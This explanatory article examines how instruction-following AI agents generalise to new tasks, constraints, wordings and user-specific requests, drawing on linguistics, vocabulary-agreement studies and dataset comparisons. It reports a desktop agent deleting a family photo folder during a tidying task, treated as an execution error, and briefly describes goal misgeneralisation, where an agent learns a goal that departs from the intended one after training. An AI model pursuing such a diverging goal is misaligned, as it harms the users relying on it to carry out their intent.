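# How instruction-following agents generalise to new and personalised user requests

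## What it means to generalise to new instructions

An instruction-following agent is an AI system that carries out requests in ordinary language, called instructions. It might draft a letter, call a software tool to reorganise the files on a laptop, or move a robot arm to clear a table. Developers train and test these agents on instruction datasets, which are fixed collections of instructions paired with correct responses or with checks on the result. They then release the agents to people who can ask for anything. An agent generalises if it behaves correctly on instructions it was not trained on.

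*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes effective instruction-following agents as ones that carry out the actions or reach the goal an instruction specifies, and that "can generalize to unseen instructions during testing". Most of the work it surveyed used artificial language, which a program generated from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary, and placed the agent in a simulated world with commands such as "Go to the red hat". A researcher could have listed every possible command, and an unseen one was often a new combination of familiar parts. For example, one system learned to treat "visit" and "pick up" as parallel, so practice at visiting two objects and picking up one of them helped it to pick up the other. Users of general assistants can type anything, so their instructions are not limited to a fixed grammar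 and vocabulary.

### How developers build an agent

Most current agents start as language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is poor at answering requests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's training handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text.

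Instruction tuning turns this predictor into a model that responds to instructions. The developer trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that similar responses become more probable. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that this training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), whereas putting a few examples into a prompt does not.

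In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, receives a score for each, and is updated to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the result or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Verma explains that instruction tuning maximises the likelihood of tokens a demonstrator wrote, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of tokens the model itself writes. The model can therefore find a strategy that no demonstration contained. How much this adds is less clear. In Verma's runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points, which looks more like using old abilities more reliably than acquiring new ones.

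OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case of the full sequence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained language model, and hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked alternative outputs for another 33,000. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The model could also answer questions about code, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the tuning data. The researchers found this by trying the model out and did not measure how often it succeeded, so the result shows only that learning can carry over to kinds of instruction that are rare in the tuning data.

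Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a recent example with a fully open training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stage on selected material, then instruction tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days, and the training that turned it into an assistant took about nine. The stages overlap somewhat because the team deliberately mixed some instruction data into the later part of base training.

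Commercial developers disclose less, but what they disclose matches this outline. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it pretrained the model and then post-trained it to be an assistant. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI attributes its models' step-by-step reasoning to reinforcement learning.

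### Four ways in which a request can be new

Suppose an agent's training included many instructions to sort files into folders by date, and the agent does this well. Its owner now wants help with a messy folder of photographs. This request can fall outside the agent's training in four ways.

An instruction may be new because the task is new. For example, an agent that sorts photos by date without error may still have no method for comparing them, which it needs to find near-identical shots and keep the sharpest of each set.

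An instruction can also be new because it adds unfamiliar constraints to a familiar task. A constraint is a condition that the result must meet. For example, an agent sorting pictures might have to put no more than two hundred in each folder and keep every file's original name. Both conditions are simple to state, and a short program could check them, but the agent may never have seen one of them in training, or may never have seen the two together.

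Phrasing is the wording of a request. "Sort these photographs into folders by year" and "these pictures are a mess, can you give each year its own folder?" are requests for the same result. If the training examples were all worded like the first, the second is a new wording of a task the agent was trained on.

Finally, a request can be new because of the user or the situation rather than the wording. A wedding photographer and the parent of a toddler may both type "tidy up my photographs". The photographer needs every picture kept and grouped by client, while the parent would be glad to have blurred near-duplicates deleted, though perhaps not until the backup drive arrives. The agent cannot tell from the sentence alone which of these people it is working for. A request is personalised when carrying it out correctly depends on facts about the particular user, and underspecified when the available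 context does not settle which action the user wants. Many requests are both, but a personalised request may be clear to an agent that knows its user well.

The four categories can overlap. "Put them in order, but by who is in them" could count as a new constraint on sorting or as a new task, since it requires recognising faces. In robotics, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses different categories: unseen expressions, open-world references (mentions of things beyond a fixed inventory) and new compositions of familiar skills and objects. Unseen expressions are new phrasings and new compositions are a mild form of new task, but none of the three categories covers differences between users.

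Distinguishing the four helps when interpreting a result. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by user, so that nobody who had contributed to the training data appeared in the test. This split tests how well a model handles new wording. It is probably a weaker test of new tasks, because the test customers used the same product, where open-ended text generation made up nearly half of the prompts in one of the training sets. It hardly tests whether a model can handle requests whose meaning depends on the user, because contractors, not customers, judged the responses. A response that matched the contractor's guess about what the customer wanted would have passed.

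### Intent and the literal words

Intent is the outcome the user wants, which an instruction may state only in part. An agent could obey "tidy up my photographs" by moving nine thousand files into a single new folder, which would clear the desktop without helping the owner.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI system that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and calls the difference the instruction-intention gap. He illustrates the first with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel considers the gap hard to close because doing so may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what a phrase implies. He also argues that an agent should not always do what its user intends,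 since people can form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful to others. Whether the agent can tell what the user intends is a separate question, which arises even when the intention is harmless, such as wanting a neat folder.

Developers say they want models to act on users' intentions. Ouyang and colleagues aimed to train models to act on both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ties helpfulness to care for people's "deep interests and intentions". These statements describe what developers want, but don't show how often models achieve it.

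An agent can understand a request and still carry it out badly. The Indian Express reported in *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* that the investor Nick Davidov had asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, he agreed, and a folder with fifteen years of family photographs disappeared. Apple's support staff then pointed him to a feature that could restore them. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation, from a screenshot, that its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate empty folder. If that explanation is right, the agent understood the request well enough but made a mistake in executing it. The explanation deserves some caution because the model generated it after the event, and the whole story rests on the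 user's own posts. Still, the folder would be missing whether the agent misunderstood the request or ran a faulty command, so anyone measuring how well an agent grasps intent needs a way to distinguish the two.

### Held-out tests and overfitting

Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which determines which tasks appear, how often, and in whose words. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere, so it performs well on those examples and badly on new ones. For example, if every folder of photographs in training came with an instruction to sort by date, the agent could learn to sort photographs by date and ignore the instruction, and it would still get all of those examples right.

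When the training recordings show a robot always doing the same thing in a given scene, the trained model will often ignore the instruction there and copy the recorded behaviour, according to *π0.7* (2026), the technical report on a general-purpose robot model.

The standard way to check whether an agent generalises to new instructions is a held-out test, which uses tasks, constraints or phrasings that the developers deliberately kept out of training. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on a physical robot controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The robot was given eight instructions from the model's training and eight held-out ones about the same objects, with five tries at each. It succeeded in 20 of 40 tries on the training instructions and 6 of 40 on the held-out ones. The paper describes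 the comparison as preliminary. The two sets also differed in how they combined picking up and stacking, so some of the drop may reflect harder tasks rather than unfamiliar instructions.

Training scores can also mislead when the quantity that training rewards diverges from the one the developer cares about. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, a decline that showed up only in a separate evaluation.

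A held-out test is informative only if its material is absent from the training data, which is hard to establish when that data runs to trillions of tokens. An instruction that is missing from the tuning data may still have appeared in earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues warn that test questions can leak into the data of these earlier stages and undermine conclusions about what reinforcement learning achieved. In their own experiments on this question, they removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning data and the earlier text. This was possible because they had all the training data, which outsiders lack when they study a model whose data is undisclosed.

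An agent's success rate on a clean test is a fair estimate of its chance of getting the next request right if that request comes from the same distribution as the test. But users may make different kinds of requests, and better agents shift the distribution because what people ask for depends partly on what they have found the agent can do. When Ouyang and colleagues began, they had to ask contractors to invent instructions because customers did not often submit any to the ordinary GPT-3. Most of their later prompts came from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

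Neither rules nor examples can cover every request an agent will receive. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and it argues in its announcement of the document that models must generalise from broad principles to exercise good judgement in novel situations. Verma describes a search agent that had seen hundreds of examples of people searching a second time after poor results. Given a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that teaching this decision by example alone would require demonstrating every situation the model will ever face.

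An agent learns from a finite set of examples but must handle requests that nobody could list in advance. Its good behaviour so far is some evidence that it will handle the next request well, but an agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and departs from it later, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. How far to trust the agent may also depend on how the request is new. An agent that copes with any wording of "sort these by year" could still delete spare frames that a wedding photographer wants to keep.

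## Why the possible instructions cannot be listed

An agent has to generalise because its developer cannot train and test it on every instruction that users might give. Linguists have a standard argument that the possible instructions in a language like English cannot all be listed. A language has a limited number of words, but some of its grammatical rules are recursive, which means that they can apply to their own output. For example, "then" joins two commands into a longer command, which can be extended in the same way, so "sort the photographs, then rename them" can become "sort the photographs, then rename them, then copy them to the backup drive". If a speaker can always apply such a rule once more, there is no longest command, and so there are infinitely many commands.

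Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, traces the idea to a remark that linguists attribute to Wilhelm von Humboldt, that language makes "infinite use of finite means". In the 1950s Noam Chomsky gave it a mathematical form, the generative grammar, a finite set of rules that defines a language as everything the rules can build. Two rules are enough to define an infinite language of commands. One makes "wait" a command, and the other makes a new command by joining any two commands with "then". *The Faculty of Language* (Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, 2002) included recursion in the human language faculty and credited it with producing an infinite range of expressions from a finite set of elements. This property is usually called discrete infinity. It is discrete because sentences consist of whole words, so a sentence can have six words or seven, but not six and a half.

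### Whether a language is really infinite

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2010 that linguists had assumed, but never established, that a language has infinitely many sentences. As Nefdt explains their objection, the standard argument compares sentences with the whole numbers, which never run out because each has a successor. The comparison works only if every sentence has a longer successor, and anyone who assumes that has already assumed the conclusion.

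*Applying Logic* (Pullum, 2012), a set of lecture slides, parodies the inference that a sentence can be lengthened forever and stay grammatical. A dog's mother is a dog, and so is her mother, so by the same reasoning every female ancestor was a dog. That conclusion is false, because dogs descend from wolves that people domesticated only about 15,000 years ago. Adding steps to a command might be similar. Each "then" seems harmless, but a command with ten thousand of them may no longer be acceptable English, even if nobody can say which "then" was one too many. Pullum asks for grounds to believe that lengthening always preserves grammaticality and does not gradually stop doing so.

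A recursive rule does not guarantee that a language is infinite either. Nefdt describes a small grammar, devised by Pullum and Scholz, whose recursive rule can apply only once given the words available. Pullum's later paper *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language* adds that any generative grammar, by design, either sets a maximum sentence length or produces infinitely many sentences. He prefers grammars made of statements that a well-formed sentence must satisfy, such as that the subject comes before the predicate. Those statements could be true of a dozen sentences or of infinitely many. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) objects that linguists argue in a circle when they sometimes derive infinity from recursion and sometimes justify recursion by pointing to infinity. It concludes that discrete infinity is a modelling choice.

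In 1957, Chomsky wrote that linguists assume languages are infinite "in order to simplify the description of these languages" (quoted in Kornai, 2014, *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*). Kornai illustrates this with a grammar that tosses a coin. On tails it produces "great-" and tosses again, and on heads it produces "grandfather was a true pioneer" and stops. This grammar needs only two states, one for each side of the coin, and its sentences have no maximum length. Banning sentences with nine or more "greats" would make the language finite, but the grammar would then need at least ten states to keep count. The infinite version is simpler, which is a good reason to use it as a model but weak evidence that English is infinite.

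According to Nefdt, the linguist Riny Huybregts treats languages as infinite by default, because the mental procedure for building sentences has no built-in limit, even if people only ever produce a finite part of what it allows. Nefdt finds Pullum and Scholz's challenge to the claim that languages are infinite convincing, but notes that it does not show they are finite.

In 1984, Langendoen and Paul Postal argued that languages contain more sentences than there are whole numbers. In *Just how big are natural languages?* (2010), Langendoen agrees that the size of languages is an open question. Linguists have direct evidence about a finite set of sentences, and their grammars project an infinite one. The real language lies somewhere between the two, and linguists cannot say where without showing that the grammar does not produce sentences outside the language. Langendoen suggests asking what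 speakers need. He grants that a large finite set of sentences would meet everyone's needs, because everyone has limited time. Without that limit, he thinks the answer may differ from one community to another, so some languages could be infinite and others finite.

Even if a language had a finite number of sentences, that would help the developer little, because users can spread a request over several sentences. Kornai discusses Pirahã, an Amazonian language that, according to the linguist Daniel Everett, has no recursive constructions. Its speakers may be unable to say "I caught a fish and a bird" in one sentence, but they can say it in two. Similarly, a user whose language lacked a word for "then" could type the next command as a new sentence, and the agent would still have to carry out both in order.

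A language model has a finite number of possible inputs because it can read only a limited number of tokens at once. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs that are ten tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a more useful count would include only commands that someone might plausibly give.

### Counting ordinary commands

If a household robot accepts only commands to put an object somewhere, such as "put the blue cup on the shelf", and knows 50 objects, 10 adjectives and 20 places, it can be given 50 × 10 × 20 = 10,000 commands. A developer with a decent budget could demonstrate all of them, since InstructGPT's contractors wrote more than 10,000 demonstrations.

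If the robot also understands "then", a user can join any two of these commands, which gives 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, pairs. Joining three gives a trillion sequences, which would take more than 31,000 years to read aloud at one per second.

Removing the many silly commands would still leave too many to list. Few people will ask for the soft hammer to go in the kettle, or want the same cup moved three times in a row. But even if nine out of ten single commands were nonsense, the remaining thousand would still form a billion sequences of three.

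Constraints multiply in the same way. Suppose a writing assistant can handle 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit, a required title or a ban on commas. A user can pick three different types in (25 × 24 × 23) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 2,300 ways. If each type has ten settings, such as word limits of 50, 100 or 150, each combination has 1,000 versions, and the total is 2.3 million. Each version could apply to a letter, a summary or a wedding speech, which multiplies the total again.

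The number of possible instructions grows even faster when they can include conditions. An agent tidying photographs might check five facts about each picture: whether it is blurred, whether it has a near-duplicate, whether it shows a face, whether it is more than a year old, and whether a backup exists. Each fact is either true or false, so there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 kinds of photograph. An instruction such as "delete the blurred ones, unless they show a face or have no backup" selects some of these kinds for deletion. The user can choose to delete or keep each kind, so there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, different deletion policies, counting each policy once however many ways it can be worded. In describing an imaginary finite language, Langendoen gives the general formula that *k* simple sentences, combined with "and", "or" and "not", yield 2<sup>2<sup>*k*</sup></sup> logically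 distinct statements. With ten facts instead of five, the number of policies has more than three hundred digits.

These totals would matter less if people mostly asked for the same few things. Kornai's coin-tossing language has infinitely many sentences, but half the time the grammar produces the plain "grandfather" sentence, and a list of the ten shortest sentences would cover 99.9% of its output. Kornai compares this language with one that has six messages, for reporting the roll of a fair die. The comparison uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, which depends on how probable each message is. The six-message language carries more information per message, about 2.6 bits compared with 2 for the infinite language, because its messages are equally likely and so harder to predict.

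How evenly requests are distributed may matter more to a developer than how many are possible. If all trillion three-step commands were equally likely, a dataset of a million different ones would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing the next user's command. But a very short list would cover nearly all requests if users were as repetitive as the grandfather grammar.

### What the count leaves out

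These totals assume a fixed vocabulary, but users do not keep to one. Pullum notes that a generative grammar covers only sentences made from a finite list of words, yet people can readily tell that something is a sentence even when it contains a newly invented word. An office assistant will meet new names every day. For example, "Move the Wexcombe invoices into the new tracker" may refer to a client who signed up yesterday and software that came out last month. Kornai adds that some ways of forming words are recursive, such as adding "anti-" or joining nouns together, so a complete list of words may be no more possible than a complete list of sentences.

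Numbers cause a similar problem. One of Kornai's examples is an order to a broker for exactly 37,272 shares. A training set could contain thousands of share orders without including that number. An agent that bought 37,000 shares because round numbers were common in its training would get the order wrong.

New words and numbers make the list of sentences longer, but even a complete list of English sentences would not cover everything users can ask for, because some sentences can express many different requests. "Now do the same for the other two" contains only common words and could easily appear in a dataset. It is a request to rename two more files if the agent has just renamed one, but to cancel two more meetings if it has just cancelled one. A list would include the sentence once, perhaps with one correct response, although the correct response depends on the conversation. "Put it in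 the usual place" also depends on context, in this case an arrangement that only the user may know about.

### Whether size makes the problem hard

It is tempting to conclude that agents must struggle with new instructions because there are so many. Arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. There are infinitely many sums, but Nefdt gives a standard definition of addition that settles all of them in two lines:

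*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

Here S(*y*) means the number after *y*. The first line is the rule that adding zero changes nothing. The second is the rule that adding the number after *y* to *x* gives the number after *x* + *y*. Applying the second rule twice turns 5 + 2 into the number two places after 5 + 0. The first rule reduces 5 + 0 to 5, so the answer is 7. A machine that follows these rules can add numbers that no one has added before, without examples of them.

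Many philosophers and linguists think that meaning works in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle of compositionality, which is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. Supporters point out that people can understand a vast range of expressions on first hearing (productivity), and that someone who understands certain expressions can usually understand others that recombine the same parts (systematicity). If the robot's commands work like this, a developer who teaches it about eighty words (50 objects, 10 adjectives, 20 places, "put" and "then") has given it what it needs for all trillion three-step commands.

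Very long sentences don't seem to be the source of the difficulty either. Kornai found that sentences average 10.8 words in a web collection of about a trillion words of English. He also finds it hard to think of a puzzling English construction that needs an example of ten or more words. One of his examples, "Find someone you despise that I hired", has seven. Kornai is writing about grammar, and he thinks linguists should explain short sentences before worrying about arbitrarily long ones. His point probably applies to agents too, since they can easily get a short instruction like "do the same for the other two" wrong.

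A better explanation for the difficulty is that an agent may not learn the parts separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that compositionality does not dictate what the parts are, and that a frozen expression such as "a lot of" can be treated as a single unit. Training examples do not usually mark the parts either. If every cup in the robot's training was red, the robot could learn "red cup" as the name of one thing and respond correctly until someone asked for a red plate. How often trained systems fail to recombine familiar parts is an experimental question.

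An agent can also combine parts too freely. Kornai notes that a rule letting speakers pile up adjectives gives "big white dog", but the same kind of rule for words like "every" and "some" gives "every some dog", which is not English. Instructions that work separately may not combine freely either. An agent may have learned to keep a message under fifty words and, separately, to name every guest and what each is bringing. If a user asks for both and there are fifteen guests, the agent has to write in a clipped style that neither constraint required alone, and with sixty guests it cannot satisfy both.

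Learning the parts of instructions also does not remove the difficulty of context. Szabó (2017), in *Compositionality*, reports that critics of the principle point to expressions whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions, the surrounding talk or the setting, although their parts show no such dependence. For example, a robot may be told to "make the room brighter". At noon this probably means opening the blinds, and at midnight it means switching on a lamp. The robot has to find out whether it is dark outside, and practice at combining words will not provide that information. A supporter of compositionality could say, perhaps rightly, that the words mean the same thing at both times and only the way to carry them out changes, but the robot would still need the information to act.

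## How people's wording varies and how much a fixed dataset covers

Two people who want the same thing from an agent often ask for it in different words. Researchers measured this variation in the 1980s, when many computer systems responded only to the exact command words their designers had chosen. Someone who typed "erase" into a system that accepted only "delete" got an error message.

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) collected the words people chose spontaneously in five domains, including text editing, common objects, items for sale and recipes. The chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20 in every domain. Brennan (1996) gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18 in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*.

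To collect the text-editing data, the group gave 48 secretarial and high-school students pages that an author had marked for correction, and asked them to write instructions for another typist. The researchers kept only the main verb or phrase from each instruction. The three most popular choices for each operation made up only a third of the responses. Each type of correction appeared twice, and people used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases, so a good part of the variation is within individuals. When cooks chose index words for recipes, experts who taught cooking classes agreed with one another no more than novices did.

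### Calculating agreement

If a share *p* of people use a certain word, the chance that two people picked at random both use it is *p* × *p*. The chance that they agree on some word is the sum of these squares over all the words in use:

agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Suppose 30% of people ask a computer to "delete" a file, 20% say "remove", and 10% use each of "erase", "trash", "kill", "omit" and "destroy". The agreement is 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.18, the top of the range that Brennan gives. An agreement of 0.07, the bottom of the range, requires at least 15 different words, because the lowest possible agreement with *n* words is 1/*n*, when all are equally popular.

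A designer naming a command chooses a word much as any user would. If the system accepts only that word, a newcomer's first attempt will fail 82% of the time in this example. Furnas and colleagues put the failure rate of such systems at 80 to 90% in many common situations. Even if the designer surveyed users and chose their most popular word, "delete", it would fail for 70% of people.

### Unlimited aliases and their limits

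Furnas and colleagues proposed unlimited aliasing as a remedy, in which the system accepts every word that people use for a command, however rare. In the example, accepting "remove" as well as "delete" raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, and each further synonym adds ten points. They report in their introduction, which Durusau (2010) quotes in *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”*, that rich lists of aliases, weighted by probability, can raise success rates three- to fivefold.

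Aliases have diminishing returns, because the common words are added first and each later one helps fewer people. According to Brennan, even 20 synonyms for a single command brought the chance of a match to only about 80%.

A long list of aliases also makes the system's vocabulary ambiguous, because people use the same word for different commands. The students in the text-editing study used "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 for transposing it, 30 each for inserting and moving it, and 22 for deleting it. A system that always took "change" to mean "replace" would have been right in about a third of these 183 cases. Brennan reports that in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. The system can ask the user to pick from a short list of likely meanings, but that adds a step to every ambiguous command.

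Language models have largely solved the problem of varied vocabulary. Their training text contains "trash", "erase" and "kill" many thousands of times, so a user who says "trash the old drafts" will rarely have to try another verb. But a larger vocabulary does not resolve ambiguous requests. "Clean up the old drafts" might mean deleting them, moving them to an archive or correcting their spelling.

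People can understand each other despite this variation because they usually hear more than one word. The same group of researchers had 337 students at New York University describe common items without naming them. Two students describing the same item began with the same content word only about 12% of the time. Yet when 25 other people read a selection of the full descriptions, they guessed the item correctly about 80% of the time. The other words in a request can therefore compensate for an unexpected one, which is probably also why language models handle varied wording so much better than the old command systems.

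Whole sentences can vary in many more ways than single words. Brennan mentions a group of computational linguists building a system for questioning a database. They listed 7,000 ways to ask about programmers who work for department managers, using only common words and ordinary grammar. A dataset with a hundred of these would seem thorough to a reader but would cover less than 2% of the list.

### Names that two partners settle on

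Wording varies much less within a conversation than between conversations. Brennan reports that in one of the 1996 experiments she published with the psychologist Herbert Clark, people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time. But when two people talk about an object repeatedly, they come to use the same name for it, a process called lexical entrainment.

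The simplest explanation would be that both speakers choose the shortest name that identifies the object, and so arrive at the same one. Brennan and Clark tested this with a card game in which two people who could not see each other had to arrange identical sets of pictures in the same order. The first set contained only one fish, so "the fish" was enough to identify it. The next set contained several, so the players needed a more specific name, such as "the rainbow fish". They then arranged the first set again.

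In two experiments, players used exactly the same term as in the crowded set 46 to 52% of the time, instead of going back to the shortest adequate name, such as "the fish". They did this even though they had referred to about 11 other things in between. These figures are conservative, because the researchers counted "the big red dog with the tongue" as a different term from "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out".

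Brennan and Clark argue that the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. One person proposes a name, and the other accepts or amends it. If this is right, the name should be specific to the pair, and a third experiment supported that. Players who continued with the same partner tended to keep the longer name, while players given a new partner were more likely to switch to "the fish".

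A user and an agent can form such habits too. After a month with an assistant, a photographer might ask for "the Tuesday treatment" and mean a square crop, warmer colours and an upload to a client's gallery. A dataset collected from other people would not contain the phrase with that meaning. More data from other people would not help much, since each user and agent can invent their own phrases.

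Entrainment also makes some users easier to understand, because they pick up the system's vocabulary. In two further experiments, Brennan and other colleagues had people question what they took to be a database program. A user might ask which college someone attended, and the system would answer correctly but call it a school. Users adopted the system's word at the first opportunity 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. If the system first asked whether "college" meant "school", the figures rose to 94% for typing and 88% for speaking.

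It is unclear how far these rates apply to current agents. Brennan cites a suggestion that people adopt a computer's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. Users who have learned that an assistant understands almost any wording have less reason to adapt. Where they still adapt, a log of requests to one assistant partly reflects words its users picked up from it, and may be a poor guide to what people will type into a different one.

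### Dialect, second-language English and typing errors

Some differences in wording come from the variety of English a person speaks. In Scotland, "the messages" can mean the grocery shopping, so an agent asked to help with the messages might open an inbox instead of ordering food. "Half seven" means 7:30 to a British speaker, but a German speaker who translates "halb sieben" word for word will write "half seven" and mean 6:30. The words are familiar and the sentence is grammatical, so an agent that books a table for the wrong time has no obvious reason to check.

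Errors in typing and grammar are easier to study, because a researcher can take a clean test, add errors and see how far the score falls. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced a program that imitates the typing errors people make on different languages' keyboards, and people checked that its errors looked realistic. These errors consistently lowered language models' performance, most of all on tasks that required reasoning or a longer answer. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

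*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) compared several kinds of error in requests to translate a text. Spelling errors did the most damage. Simplified sentences like those second-language speakers write did not significantly reduce translation quality. The choice of original prompt, before errors were added, mattered more than the vast majority of realistic errors. A developer who tests an agent on misspelled copies of one prompt may therefore overlook a bigger source of variation, the different prompts that other users would start with.

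Second-language English and typing errors often occur together. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the combination in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* and found that it generally reduced model performance more than either did alone, although the combined drop was not the sum of the two. The pattern was clearest on closed-ended tasks and more mixed on open-ended ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests in clean standard English may overestimate how well models perform in real use.

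The results on second-language phrasing come from different tasks, so they may look inconsistent. A request to translate a paragraph is easy to recognise even when clumsily worded, but a single word can change the answer to a closed question. Agents receive both kinds of request. "Please to make this text in French" leaves little doubt about what to do, but a small slip in "move everything except the March invoices" could change which files the agent moves.

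The most dangerous slips may be those that produce another sensible request. The 8 and 9 keys are adjacent, so a user asking an agent to cancel a nine o'clock meeting can easily type 8 instead. If there is a meeting at eight, the agent will probably cancel it. A test that scores agents on recovering the user's original intent would count this as a failure, but no amount of language training would have revealed the slip, because the request is well formed. The agent would need other evidence, such as knowing that the user is hosting the eight o'clock meeting.

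### Real requests and invented ones

Developers often have too few real requests because their product is new or its users' messages are private. They can pay people to write requests, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or have a language model generate them. But invented requests may differ from real ones in ways that nobody planned.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared real and generated queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia's search assistant. They took 1,000 real queries from its logs and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write another 1,000 based on encyclopedia articles, with real queries as examples of style. The generated queries were still wordy and full of instructions, such as to answer yes or no and briefly justify the answer. An older model then rewrote them, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

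| | Real queries | Generated, unedited | Generated, rewritten as keywords | Generated, rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Containing a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

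The keyword version comes closest to the real queries in average length, but it is far more uniform. Real users sent both single words and long questions, while most of the model's keyword phrases had four to seven words. Comparing only the averages would have made the imitation look good. A simulated user, a language model that plays the user in a test, could be too uniform in the same way.

Hussain and Nielbo wanted to know whether these differences would mislead a developer. The assistant searches the encyclopedia, and a language model writes an answer from the articles it finds. A language model can also expand the query before the search, which finds more articles but takes longer. They report that this step was necessary for over 90% of the generated queries but only 27.8% of the real ones.

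That contrast is probably too strong, because the two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the best ordinary search found no articles. Based on the paper's counts, that share ranges from about 21% to 38% across the four sets of queries, with the real ones in between. A fairer comparison uses only the queries for which the choice of search method greatly affected the quality of the answer. A method with the extra step was best for 52% of these real queries and for 63 to 78% of the generated ones. The generated queries did exaggerate the need for the extra step, but by much less than the original contrast suggests.

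People tend to type keywords into an encyclopedia, but their messages to a chatbot can be much longer. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. User messages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 20 in Alpaca, a dataset of requests generated by a language model, and 110 in Dolly, which experts wrote. The lengths varied greatly, perhaps because some people paste in whole documents. Only 53% of the messages and replies were in English, whereas Alpaca and Dolly each contain a single language.

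### Testing whether one dataset covers another

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each of several datasets covers the others. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on the opening user messages in each dataset, then measured how well each copy predicted the opening messages in the other datasets. If one dataset covers another, a model trained on the first should predict the messages in the second well.

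The measure of surprise was the negative log-likelihood. For a message of *T* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on as it read them, the average is

−(ln *q*<sub>1</sub> + ln *q*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *q*<sub>*T*</sub>) / *T*

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would score ln 4, or about 1.39. With a probability of 1/8, it would score about 2.08, so lower scores indicate better coverage.

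The model trained on WildChat predicted the messages in two other datasets, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, better than any model except those trained on these datasets. It also came close to the best scores on Alpaca and Dolly. Zhao and colleagues also plotted 10,000 messages from each dataset on a map, with similar messages close together. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with those of the other datasets and filled areas that the others left empty.

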